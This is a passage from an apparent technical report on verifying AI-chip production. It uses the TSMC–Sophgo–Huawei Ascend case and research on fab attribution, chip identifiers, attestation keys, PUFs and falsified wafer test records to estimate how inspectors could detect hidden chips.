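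Order information pointed to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as an intermediary. *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (TrendForce, 2024) summarises a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC identical to the one in the 910B. TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo and reportedly gave the results of an investigation to the US authorities. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. heise online found the accusation surprising because Sophgo has links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines that depends on TSMC and had a lot to lose.

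The estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained also came from outside the laboratory. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports that Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number at more than two million, citing government officials. According to CSIS, the newer Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so two million would be enough for a million units. Its industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000.

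Anton Shilov disputes part of this account in the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which quotes the CSIS figures. He agrees that Huawei deceived TSMC but argues that the dies were for the original Ascend 910. In his view, SMIC made the dies for both later models, and the 910C has only one compute die.

Later teardowns contradict him on who made the dies. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its initial analyses of the 910C, and in October Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm had found TSMC dies and older-generation memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples. These findings don't rule out SMIC as a second source. For example, if TechInsights had opened five samples and found a TSMC die in each, TSMC's share of all 910Cs could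 still have been as low as 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Notebookcheck reports that TSMC replied that the 910C contained the die TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die". Microscopy can show that two dies share a design, but it can't easily distinguish a die made in 2023 from one made with the same masks in 2025. TSMC could have relied on its own production records for the date, and a lot number read from the die would have let an outsider check it.

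| Question | Physical analysis | Order information and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the die? | TSMC, on its N7HPC process | TSMC |
| Who ordered it? | No evidence | Sophgo, according to unnamed sources; Sophgo denies supplying Huawei |
| How many did TSMC make? | No evidence | More than 2 million (CSIS), or nearly 3 million (Heim) |
| Where did the memory come from? | Samsung and SK Hynix, in the 910C samples | CSIS thought Huawei had time to stockpile it legally |
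| Which lot and wafer? | No published finding | No published finding |

None of these accounts reports that anyone used a die identifier. TechInsights sells its full analyses to subscribers, and TSMC's investigation isn't public, so either could have used one. If the dies had readable ECIDs, TSMC could have looked up the lot and linked a particular Ascend to a particular order, not just to a matching design. That would also have shown whether the die came from the 2020 stockpile. But a chip's designer normally decides whether it has an ECID and what the number encodes. A front company would have had good reason to leave the identifier out, so an agreement that relied on ECIDs would have to require them.

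The case also exposes a gap in the reconciliation described earlier. If the reports about Sophgo are right, TSMC had not hidden any wafers. If the dies were the size of the example chip, two million of them would have taken at least 31,250 wafers, or 1,250 lots, and all of those lots could have appeared correctly in TSMC's books. The false information was about the customer, so an inspector who only balanced wafers against dies would have found nothing wrong. The discovery came from opening a finished product.

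The invoices could have provided another check on the quantity. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. According to the South China Morning Post, the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply that Sophgo's orders were worth at least $500 million. Inspectors who knew the price of a wafer could convert that sum into wafers and then die sites. When Cao (2025) summarised the report in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, it was unclear how or when the matter would end. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but Reuters reported only a possible penalty.

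In 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis examined Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SMIC makes on a newer process. It was the first chip studied in the firm's new teardown laboratory. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports that the laboratory measured 32.5 nanometres between the centres of neighbouring wires and found that the process packs transistors 38 percent less densely than Intel's 18A. Inspectors could use measurements this fine to recognise a manufacturing process without the maker's cooperation. But every lot from the same process should give nearly the same values, so inspectors could not use them to tell which lot a chip came from.

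### Attribution without a usable identifier

If a chip's fuses are blank or damaged, or inspectors have reason to distrust the number stored in them, they can use electrical measurements to investigate the chip's origin. One fab's machines may print slightly narrower wires than another's or leave a slightly thicker insulating layer, and these differences affect the resistance, leakage and speed of the finished chips.

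In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution* (2016), Helinski, Cole and colleagues tested the idea at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They designed a chip with circuits that were each sensitive to a particular manufacturing variation. Many were ring oscillators, loops of logic gates whose output switches back and forth at a speed that depends on the transistors and wires. One version of the oscillator had a third fewer contacts to the silicon, another had thinner wires in the first metal layer, and others added long, winding paths through one layer. By comparing the versions, the researchers could see which layer differed from chip to chip. Other circuits measured resistance and capacitance.

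One fab made 80 copies of the chip, and a second fab made 80 more in two lots. The researchers analysed 159 of these. They trained a classifier that combines many simple rules and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, training it on nine-tenths of the chips, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every chip had been classified. It distinguished the two fabs with up to 98.7 percent accuracy, or about two mistakes in 159. For the second fab's two lots, it reached 98.8 percent, or about one mistake in 80. Each chip carried several copies of each circuit, and the researchers considered the average across these copies the best indicator of the underlying manufacturing variation.

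Helinski and colleagues warn that they had only three lots, all made on an old 350-nanometre process, so the results could be due to chance and might not apply to other technologies. The first fab also contributed only one lot, so the experiment can't show whether the program learned to recognise the fab or only that lot. The second result shows that two lots from the same fab can differ enough for the program to separate them. To distinguish the effect of the fab from that of the lot, the researchers would have needed several lots from each fab, with some kept out of the training.

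The lot result would also be hard to extend to a hundred declared lots. If the right lot has a 98.8 percent chance of looking like a better match than any given wrong lot, and the comparisons are independent, its chance of beating all 99 wrong lots is 0.988⁹⁹, or about 30 percent. The measurements might still narrow the 100 lots to a few, which inspectors could check against shipping dates or other evidence.

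The special circuits would take up little room. Sandia's team estimated that they would occupy 5 percent of a 3 by 3 mm die or 1 percent of a 7 by 7 mm die, about half a square millimetre in both cases. That would be about 0.06 percent of the 800-square-millimetre example chip. An agreement could require such circuits in new designs, but they can't help trace existing chips.

Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, instead use parametric measurements of an ordinary commercial chip. Their membership test checks whether a chip came from an approved fab or from anywhere else. This is closer to an inspector's problem than choosing between two known fabs, because an undeclared fab would not have supplied training samples. They build a separate test for each chip design, since a fab's peculiarities affect different circuits in different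 ways. They tried the method on two large industrial datasets from a 65-nanometre radio chip that Texas Instruments made in two fabs. The abstract describes the method as effective but gives no error rates, so an inspector can't learn from it how many genuine chips the test would wrongly reject.

Most of the chips that inspectors test would probably be legitimate, so even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chips came from a secret fab, and the test was wrong 1.3 percent of the time for both secret-fab and legitimate chips. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 13 legitimate chips. A flagged chip would therefore be a reason to investigate further, but weak proof by itself.

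A membership test also can't detect every kind of cheating. Chips from the omitted 101st lot should pass, because the approved fab would have made them with the same machines and masks as the declared lots. The test would be most useful when a chip's identifier points to a declared fab but the chip was made somewhere else.

A method for identifying memory modules might help trace the memory stacks in an AI chip's package. In *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, Talukder, Menon and colleagues (2019) made modules respond faster than their specification allows, which causes errors. The pattern of errors depends on the module's design, layout and manufacture, and the researchers used it to identify modules from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. These companies also make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, though the study didn't test that kind. Telling the three manufacturers apart was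 easier than separating two fabs that make the same product, because each manufacturer has its own design. The method isn't meant to distinguish plants that work from the same layout, because it assumes they produce similar chips.

The logic chips in these studies came from 350- and 65-nanometre processes, several generations older than the processes used for current AI chips. Newer processes have more steps that can vary, but fabs also control them more tightly, so the older results are a poor guide to how well attribution would work now.

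Inspectors would also need trustworthy reference measurements. Talukder and colleagues note that test data from fabs are mostly not public, which prevents outsiders from building a classifier. An agreement could require fabs to supply the data, but a fab could supply false measurements to confuse the classifier. Inspectors would do better to take reference chips from declared wafers themselves and measure them on their own equipment. They would have to repeat this regularly because a fab's process changes over time, and they would have to allow for wear in chips that have spent years in a server.

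## Detecting invented, duplicated and copied identifiers

Measurements of the silicon may show that a chip came from an approved fab, but they can't show that the number in its fuses belongs to it. Whoever controls the tester that writes the number can choose it. A fab with chips to hide could give them false numbers. It could also leave the true numbers in place and keep the matching records from inspectors. An inspector who read a hidden chip would find one of four kinds of number:

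| Number in the chip | Example | How inspectors would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Lot K0042, wafer 40 | The lot has no such wafer |
| Unlisted | Lot K0101, wafer 7, X 5, Y 4 | The die site could exist, but no declared record mentions it |
| A reject's | Lot K0042, wafer 7, X 10, Y 4 | The sort file lists the die as scrap |
| Copied | Lot K0042, wafer 7, X 5, Y 4, in a second chip | Another chip has the same number |

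A chip's fused number may be true even if the records omit it or list it as a reject, because the deception may be in the records. The fab may have left out the chip's whole lot, as with the 101st lot, or reported a good die as scrap.

### Impossible numbers

The wafer and coordinate fields in the Tegra layout total 24 bits, so each lot code allows 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations of wafer and position. A real lot of the example chip has 25 wafers with 64 die sites each, so only 1,600 of those combinations match a real die site. Someone who picked a combination at random would have about a 1 in 10,500 chance of naming one. If they also picked the lot code at random, the chance of naming a die in one of the 100 declared lots would be about 1 in 7 billion.

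A forger who had seen a few genuine chips could do better than picking numbers at random. The example's coordinates run from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 8, which makes 80 positions, and 64 of them have a die. Anyone who knew those ranges and the number of wafers in a lot would guess a real die site 80 percent of the time, or every time if they also had a wafer map. A computer can easily run the check on every number it receives, but it will only catch careless forgeries.

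It will also catch some reading errors. Suppose an inspector reads the die at X 5, Y 4 on wafer 7 and gets one of the 24 bits wrong. Fourteen of the 24 possible errors produce an impossible number. The other ten produce the number of a different real die, which could lead to a false accusation. Inspectors should therefore read a suspicious chip more than once. If the chip also stores a hash of its number, as in the design Law describes, they can check that the two agree.

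### How many chips inspectors would have to read

Inspectors can recognise an unlisted number or a reject's number by looking it up, so they need to read only one such chip. Estimates of the chance of picking one come from work on overproduction by contract foundries. *Hardware Metering* (Koushanfar and Qu, 2001) describes a hypothetical design company that orders 10 million chips from a foundry and later learns from a market survey that about 12 million are in use. The chips are all identical, so the company can't prove that any particular one is unauthorised. If each chip had its own number and the foundry had to report them all, the company could buy chips on the market and look for numbers missing from the list.

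If n chips are unlisted and p are listed, a randomly chosen chip is unlisted with probability n/(n + p). The chance that m readings find no unlisted chips is about (p/(n + p))ᵐ, as long as m is a small part of the total. In Koushanfar and Qu's example, n is 2 million and p is 10 million, so each reading has a 1 in 6 chance of finding an unlisted chip, and 17 readings have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

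The same formula gives the sample of 18 mentioned earlier for the case where an understated yield hides 16,000 chips that carry the identifiers of declared rejects. Each reading has a probability of 16,000/104,000, or 15.4 percent, of finding a hidden chip. The chance that m readings find none is (88,000/104,000)ᵐ, which is 5.8 percent for 17 readings and 4.9 percent for 18. The sample size is close to the one for 12 million chips because it depends on the hidden share and hardly at all on the total.

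Koushanfar and Qu proposed building the identifier into the chip's control logic instead of keeping it in a separate memory, as an ECID does. A small part of that logic would be programmable, so that each chip would store its working values in a different arrangement of registers while doing the same calculations. Even their smallest test cases, with 15 registers, allowed 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, arrangements. Because the identifier would be part of how the chip works, it would be harder to remove or reverse-engineer.

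A foundry could still copy identifiers. Koushanfar (2012) acknowledges in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* that a foundry could make extra unprogrammed chips and would need only one programmed chip to copy from. She proposes instead locking each chip until the designer approves it.

### Copied numbers

A copied number passes every lookup because it belongs to a good, declared chip. Suppose the fab gives each of its 16,000 hidden chips the number of a different declared chip. The 104,000 chips then include 16,000 pairs that share a number and 72,000 chips with unique numbers. An inspector can detect the copying only by reading both chips in a pair.

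If inspectors read m of the 104,000 chips at random, the chance that both twins of a particular pair are in the sample is about (m/104,000)². The expected number of complete pairs is

16,000 × (m/104,000)².

The chance of finding no complete pair is roughly e raised to minus that number. It falls to 5 percent when the expected number reaches 3, so

m = 104,000 × √(3/16,000) ≈ 1,420.

That is about 80 times as many readings as for chips with rejects' numbers. The table gives the readings needed for a 95 percent chance in this case and two smaller ones:

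| Hidden chips | If their numbers are not on the list of good chips | If their numbers are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (understated yield) | 18 | About 1,420 |
| 1,040 (omitted lot) | About 300 | About 5,600 |
| 32 (half of one wafer) | About 9,300 | About 31,100 |

For the 32 chips, inspectors looking for twins would have to read 30 percent of all the chips in existence.

Koushanfar and Qu consider a foundry that copies its whole order. With 1,000 originals and one copy of each, the chance of finding a duplicate is 46.6 percent after 50 readings and 92.6 percent after 100. These figures are the chance of catching a foundry that cheated on this scale, although Koushanfar and Qu describe them as the designer's confidence that the foundry is honest. A foundry that made only ten copies would probably pass the same test.

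They also note that a dishonest foundry is hardest to catch if it spreads its copies evenly over the originals. If the example fab reused only 1,000 good numbers for its 16,000 hidden chips, each number would be in 17 chips, and about 500 readings would be enough.

Inspectors would need far fewer readings if they had a register of chips and their locations. If two owners registered twins, they would submit the same number, and a computer search would find the duplicate. If the fab's customers registered only one chip from each pair, an inspector who found the other would see that its number was registered to a different building. The figure of 1,420 applies only when inspectors can read chips but don't know where each one should be. With a complete register, the cheat has to keep inspectors from reading one chip of every pair.

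A duplicate could also have an innocent cause, such as the untested identifiers in ST's cheaper chips or the software error that returns zero for every Tegra210. Inspectors should compare the two chips before accusing anyone. The die at X 5, Y 4 passed with a few faulty blocks switched off. If the test records identify those blocks, the genuine chip should have the same ones switched off. A forger could switch off working blocks in a copy to match, but couldn't repair any that were faulty.

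### Whether inspectors can sample the hidden chips

All these odds hold only if inspectors are as likely to read a hidden chip as any other. That is a reasonable assumption for the commercial problem Koushanfar and Qu had in mind, because a foundry that overproduces wants to sell the extra chips, so they end up on the same market as the legitimate ones. A government hiding chips for its own use would have no such reason to put them where inspectors could read them.

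Inspectors would need far more readings if the assumption failed even partly. If only 160 of the 16,000 hidden chips were in data centres open to inspection, and those 160 carried the numbers of rejected chips, inspectors would need about 1,650 readings instead of 18. Random sampling would therefore mainly deter a cheat from using hidden chips openly or selling them to companies that inspectors visit.

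The same limit applies to a method for estimating the total number of chips in use. Wei, Koushanfar and Potkonjak (2011), in *Integrated Circuit Digital Rights Management Techniques Using Physical Level Characterization*, adapt a technique that biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked fish in later catches. For two samples of chips, the estimate is the product of the sample sizes divided by the number of chips that appear in both.

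Suppose inspectors read 10,000 chips and later read another 10,000. If the declared 88,000 chips were the only ones, about 1,136 should appear in both samples. With 104,000 chips in use, the overlap should be about 962. Chance would move these figures by only about 30, so the inspectors could tell the two cases apart without any list from the fab.

Wei and colleagues tested their method only in simulations. Sampling 0.5 percent of the chips gave an error of 2.2 percent for a population of 10 million, but 15 percent for 1 million. They recognised chips by physical properties, such as the voltage at which each transistor switches on, partly because an untrusted manufacturer could alter an assigned number. If a fab copied ECIDs and inspectors relied on them, the inspectors could mistake a chip in the second sample for a different one they had already read, and the estimate would be too low.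 Physical properties would distinguish chips with the same ECID, but the method would still estimate only the number of chips that inspectors can reach.

### Keys and certificates

An ECID isn't secret, so anyone who can read it knows everything needed to write it into another chip. A chip can prove its identity more convincingly with a pair of mathematically linked keys. It signs messages with a private key that it never reveals, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. To test a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip returns a signed reply that includes the nonce. A forger can't reuse a recorded reply because it wouldn't contain the new nonce.

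Nvidia's H100 has such a key. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system by intercepting traffic between the software and the GPU and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Nvidia gives each GPU a unique device identity key, stored in fuses during manufacturing. According to the researchers' evidence, only one security processor inside the GPU can read this key. When the GPU starts, it combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

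An inspector also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. The proof is a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement about a key:

| Certificate | Role | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's own starting point of trust | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | Links the root to the provisioner | Driver |
| Provisioner | Belongs to the authority that certifies individual GPUs | Driver |
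| Device identity | Identifies one GPU | GPU |
| Attestation | Contains the public key for checking the GPU's reports | GPU |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It then checks the signatures along the chain and queries an online Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It requests a signed report from the GPU only after these checks. Nvidia's format for the results has fields for the nonce, the status of the certificates and the reason for any revocation.

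A fab could write the ECID of the die at X 5, Y 4 on wafer 7 into a hidden chip. The hidden chip could show that number but couldn't sign as the original, because it has a different private key. Its own key and certificate might still be valid, though, and a standard check would then confirm that it is a genuine GPU. The check wouldn't detect the copied ECID, because Nvidia's attestation results don't include the lot, wafer or die position. To catch the copy, inspectors would need a list of the public key belonging to each ECID, so they could see that the hidden chip's key doesn't match the one listed.

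The signature also has to come from the chip in front of the inspector. A dishonest server could pass the nonce to the genuine chip in another building and return that chip's valid signature. Inspectors could prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network during the test, or by reading the chip on their own equipment.

### If a key leaks

According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 is not designed to resist an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside, because such work is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. A government laboratory might accept that risk, since it could sacrifice a few chips to obtain their keys. Someone might also steal the keys from the factory's computers.

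A forger who obtained one chip's private key could make another device that answers as that chip. The copied ECID would match the copied key, so inspectors would again have to find both devices. They could then send both the same challenge at the same moment, and two valid answers would prove that the key had been copied. Each stolen key provides only one identity, so a cheat disguising 16,000 chips would have to steal 16,000 keys or reuse some, and reuse would make duplicates easier to find.

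Revoking the stolen key would make both chips that use it fail the check, including the honest owner's. Somebody would also have to notice the theft first. For the H100, Nvidia runs the service that reports revocations, so inspectors would have to rely on the chip's designer for that information. According to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open standards for data-centre hardware, the owner of a certificate system must use a separate mechanism to revoke an identity certificate permanently, such as a published list of revoked certificates. Inspectors could also keep their own list.

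A leak higher in the chain would be much worse. A forger with the provisioner's private key could certify any number of new identities that appeared genuine. Inspectors could reject everything the provisioner had signed, but they would also be rejecting the legitimate chips. If one provisioner had certified all 88,000 declared chips in the example, someone would have to identify and certify each one again.

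### Identifying the silicon itself

A chip can also be identified by its physical properties, which a stolen key doesn't change. Small variations in manufacturing make every die slightly different, and a physical unclonable function, or PUF, turns some of these differences into a string of bits. The best-studied kind uses SRAM, a fast type of memory found in almost all processors. Each SRAM cell has two nearly identical halves, and the slight mismatch between them determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Thousands of cells together produce a start-up pattern that nobody chooses and that is different for every chip.

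The pattern also varies a little each time. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a paper on identifying hardware, attributes the variation to causes including temperature, supply voltage, ageing and measurement noise. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), Wang, Selimis and colleagues measured the effect of ageing by switching 16 small Arduino computer boards on and off for two years and collecting about 175 million readings. They worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells PUF technology.

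Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues tested how temperature affects two closely related STM32 microcontrollers, using 14 of each (*Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, 2026). They recorded a reference pattern for every chip at 25 °C and compared it with later readings at 10, 25 and 50 °C.

| Chips | Conditions | Average share of bits that differ from the reference |
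|---|---|---|
| Arduino boards | At the start | 2.49% |
| Arduino boards | After two years | 2.97% |
| STM32F401RE | 25 °C | 3.87% |
| STM32F401RE | 50 °C | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 25 °C | 4.24% |
| STM32F446RE | 50 °C | 7.72% |

The highest single error rate in the temperature test was 11.4 percent. Chips can reduce these errors by using only their steadiest cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports error rates of 1 to 1.7 percent after this selection, including in tests at up to 80 °C and after five hours of continuous operation.

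Patterns from different chips differ much more. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 46.8 percent, which is below 50 percent because about 63 percent of the cells in their chips started as 1. Two unrelated patterns therefore agree slightly more often than coin tosses would.

Suppose inspectors compare 256 bits. Two readings of the same chip would differ in about 8 bits at a 3 percent error rate, and in about 29 at the worst rate that Zeinzinger and colleagues recorded. Readings of two different chips would differ in about 120. If inspectors count two readings as a match when they differ in 64 bits or fewer, and the bits vary independently, two different chips have less than a one in a trillion chance of matching by accident. A set of 104,000 chips contains 5.4 billion pairs, so the chance of at least one accidental match is about 0.3 percent.

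A short or imprecise fingerprint would be much less reliable. Vaidya, Singh and Prabhakar, in *Order Statistics based Collision Analysis for PUFs*, studied identifiers based on single measurements, such as a small voltage offset, in 38 devices. They found that the chance of no two devices colliding is about

e^(−dN²/(2√π σ)),

where N is the number of devices, σ is the spread of the measurement between devices and d is the smallest gap that a reader can distinguish. For one of their measurements σ was 912. With a gap of 1, all 38 devices would be distinguishable with a probability of 64 percent. For 76 devices this falls to 17 percent, because the exponent grows with the square of N. A single measurement would therefore be useless for 104,000 chips.

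Some systems turn the start-up pattern into a secret key, which fails if even one bit is wrong. They use a fuzzy extractor, which stores correction data when the manufacturer first records the chip and uses it to repair later readings. Wang and colleagues cite error-correcting codes that work at error rates of up to 25 percent, well above the rates in the table. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* notes that stronger correction needs more redundant bits and therefore costs more.

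If a fab copied an ECID into another chip, that chip would keep its own start-up pattern, so inspectors with a reference for the original would notice the difference, even if the forger had also stolen the original's private key. But the inspectors would have to read the pattern themselves, because software the owner controls could return a recording of the original's pattern. They would also have to cut the power completely, since Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that an ordinary restart may leave the old contents in the memory. The evidence comes from small microcontrollers, of which the STM32 chips were made on a 90-nanometre process. Inspectors would need new measurements of error rates for large AI chips, which run hotter and are made on much newer processes.

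### The enrolment problem

A key or a PUF can show that a chip is the same one somebody recorded earlier, in a step called enrolment. The value of this evidence depends on who enrolled the chip. If the inspected party enrols the chips, it can give an undeclared chip a genuine identity.

Manufacturers have practical reasons to enrol devices on the production line. Nvidia (2026) describes certificate authorities that directly certify the devices for its switch trays, which connect the GPUs in a large system. Each manufacturing facility has separate authorities. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-9 network adapter also receives its device certificate during manufacturing. The GPU chain includes a provisioner, but these documents don't cover where it certifies GPUs.

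Suppose the example chips receive their keys and certificates at a test house that the fab controls. The fab could send the omitted 101st lot through the same machines, and its 1,040 working chips would come out with unique keys and valid certificates. Nobody would have forged or stolen anything, so the revocation service would have no reason to reject the chips. An inspector who checked only the certificates would accept them all.

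The chips would still be missing from the list of declared ECIDs and public keys, so inspectors should compare each valid certificate with that list. As with the test records, inspectors should have the list before the fab learns which chips they have found. A designer and fab working together could pair any key with any ECID when they first drew up the list, but they couldn't list more good chips than they had declared.

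The test house could also copy identities for later use. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) includes among its threats a malicious test house that steals chip identifiers and cryptographic secrets. If the test house generates a private key and writes it into the chip, it can keep a copy without opening any package. A chip that generates its own key and releases only the public half avoids this problem, but the test house can still enrol as many chips as it likes.

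PUFs don't remove the need for trust either. Raj and colleagues propose using a PUF to give each chip an unclonable identifier and storing it in a cloud database, but the database wouldn't show whether the chip came from a declared wafer. *InterPUF* (2026), a scheme for identifying the separate dies in a package, assumes that no single company in the supply chain is fully trustworthy, but also that enrolment takes place in a trusted environment. Arranging that environment would be the difficult part under an AI agreement.

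Inspectors could themselves enrol the chips. The Open Compute Project's approach allows one device to carry identity certificates from several independent owners, and Nvidia's ConnectX-9 has spare slots for customers' certificate chains. If AI chips offered the same feature, an inspectorate could add its own certificate, linking the chip's key to its ECID. Its officers would have to connect to each chip directly, either at final test or when the chips arrived at a declared data centre.

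The fab in the example declared 88,000 good chips. If it presented all 104,000 for enrolment, the inspectors would count 16,000 more than declared. If it presented only 88,000, the other 16,000 would have no inspectorate certificate, and one reading would be enough to recognise any that later turned up in a seizure or a data centre, even if their factory certificates were genuine. At one minute per chip, one enrolment station would need 61 days for the declared output, and ten stations would need about six.

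## Detecting forged or selectively edited test records

If inspectors certified chips themselves, they would know how many the fab had presented, but they would still be relying on the fab's claim that the other dies failed. In the example, the fab declares 72,000 rejects when only 56,000 dies failed, and the false entries are in its wafer sort files.

In *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management*, Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues (2022) assume that any breach of a chip's security will appear as an anomaly in data that companies already collect. They propose using statistical models to trace each anomaly to the stage that caused it, without adding anything to the chip. The threats they consider include hidden circuits, recycled chips and defective chips that a rogue employee ships. A fab that edits its own test records is harder to catch because it can choose false data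 that are consistent with the rest of the data.

### What each kind of falsification leaves behind

A fab could invent a complete file for a wafer, or keep the real file and relabel some good dies as failures. It could also submit an old wafer's data under a new number. Or it could tighten the test limits so that good dies fail without anyone editing the results.

| Falsification | What is still true | What it may leave behind |
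|---|---|---|
| Invented file | Possibly nothing | No matching tester job or probe contacts; measurements that don't fit the wafer's history |
| Relabelled dies | Most of the map | Failed dies with passing measurements or full-length test times |
| Copied data | Everything, but for another wafer | Nearly identical numbers in two files |
| Altered limits | Every measurement | A changed limit or program revision; many rejects just outside the new limit |

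### The pattern of failures on the wafer

Real failures are rarely spread evenly across a wafer. A scratch can cross several neighbouring dies, and many process steps are less uniform near the edge. *Towards a General Framework to Embed Advanced Machine Learning* (2021) explains that characteristic spatial patterns in wafer test data can reveal a process problem.

Failures on wafer 7 are concentrated at the edge. Of its 64 die sites, 24 are edge sites, with no complete die on at least one side. Eighteen of these edge dies failed (75 percent), compared with 6 of the 40 dies further in (15 percent). If the wafer's 24 failures had fallen at random, about nine would be on the edge.

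To hide ten points of yield, the fab has to relabel an average of 6.4 good dies per wafer as failures. If it picked six at random from the 40 good dies on wafer 7, about five would be in the interior. The map would then show about 11 interior failures instead of six. The edge would still look worse than the interior, so an inspector who saw only this map would have no reason to question it.

The lower yield wouldn't look strange on one wafer either. Even if every die had the same independent 65 percent chance of passing, the number of good dies would have a standard deviation of 3.8, and real wafers usually vary more than that. *Characterization of the FE-I4B pixel readout chip production run* (2013) describes chips made for a particle detector at CERN. The first 30 wafers tested had an average yield of 60 percent, and most fell between 48 and 73 percent. Three were much lower and one reached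 83 percent. Most wafers near the middle of the 48 to 73 percent range could lose ten percentage points and stay within it.

Simple tests for clustering can also mislead. One counts the pairs of neighbouring dies in which both failed. Wafer 7 has 110 pairs of dies that share a side, and both dies failed in 13 of them. Random placement would give about 15, so this test finds no clustering, even though the wafer has an obvious edge problem. It misses the pattern because the edge is only one die wide.

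Inspectors would learn more by combining results from several wafers. In a lot of 25 wafers like wafer 7, the 1,000 interior sites should have about 150 failures, but randomly relabelling good dies as failures would raise this to about 286. Inspectors could recognise the excess if they had watched the testing of a similar lot. The fab couldn't avoid the excess by relabelling only edge dies, because wafer 7 has just six good edge dies, and the fab would have to record every edge die on nearly every wafer as a failure.

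The fab could place false failures next to real ones, but genuine clusters have physical causes that other records may show. *Characterisation of the first wafer-scale prototype for the ALICE ITS3 upgrade* (2025) describes an example from another CERN detector, where faults in the sensors' power network were more common on odd-numbered wafers than on even-numbered ones. The process-monitoring data showed small differences in the metal wiring between the two groups, and the researchers concluded that the groups had gone through slightly different conditions. If a fab invented a group of bad wafers, inspectors could check the process-monitoring data for a similar difference. This check wouldn't help if the fab relabelled the same number of dies on every wafer, because no group of wafers would look worse than the rest.

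Bad wafers should also have prompted a response in the fab. According to *Towards a General Framework to Embed Advanced Machine Learning*, a wafer with many failures triggers an alarm or some other action. Inspectors could ask for records of the resulting holds and machine repairs, and for the engineers' reports. If a fab declared a sudden fall in yield and nobody investigated it, the engineers may have known that the failures weren't real.

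A copied map is easier to spot. If each die site failed independently, at the edge and interior rates of wafer 7, two wafers would have identical pass/fail maps about once in 10 billion comparisons. The 2,500 declared wafers form 3.1 million pairs, so the chance of any accidental match is about 1 in 3,300. If the fab changed a few results in the copy, the measurements would still be too similar to have come from two different wafers. But inspectors can find a copy only if they have the original, so they would want the fab's older files as well as those for the declared lots.

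### Measurements and limits

If the fab changes only a die's bin, the bin will not match the die's measurements. Software can detect this by applying the test program's rules to each die's measurements and comparing the result with the recorded bin. For example, the die at X 6, Y 1 on wafer 7 has a leakage current of 3.1 A, below the limit of 4.5 A, so the software would flag it if the file listed it as a leakage reject.

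To remove the contradiction, the fab would also have to change the measurement. Neighbouring dies go through the process under similar conditions, so they usually have similar leakage. A recorded value of 5.2 A among neighbours at about 3 A would be an outlier. A real defect can also cause an outlier, so a single case would be weak evidence of forgery. It would be much harder to explain thousands of rejects with normal neighbours on every side if leakage had risen gradually towards the wafer's edge in the lots inspectors watched, and the isolated rejects appeared only in the other lots.

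A fab may have good reasons to reject dies that meet every fixed limit. For example, *Towards a General Framework to Embed Advanced Machine Learning* describes dynamic PAT, a screening method that calculates limits from the spread of the measured values and removes the outliers. Inspectors could repeat the calculation, which shouldn't reject a die with the same leakage as its neighbours.

Other rejections depend more on judgement. *Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (2024) reports on light sensors for a dark matter experiment. The team discarded about 1 percent of production because the dies had defective contact pads that might cause trouble during assembly. A fab could hide good dies by recording them under a similar category, so inspectors would want photographs of the defects or the dies themselves.

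Altering the test limits leaves no contradiction in the records, because the dies do fail the test that the program ran. A single limit can have a large effect on yield. For the FE-I4B chip, the limit on faulty pixels, which allowed errors in only 0.2 percent of a chip's pixels, affected yield more than any other limit.

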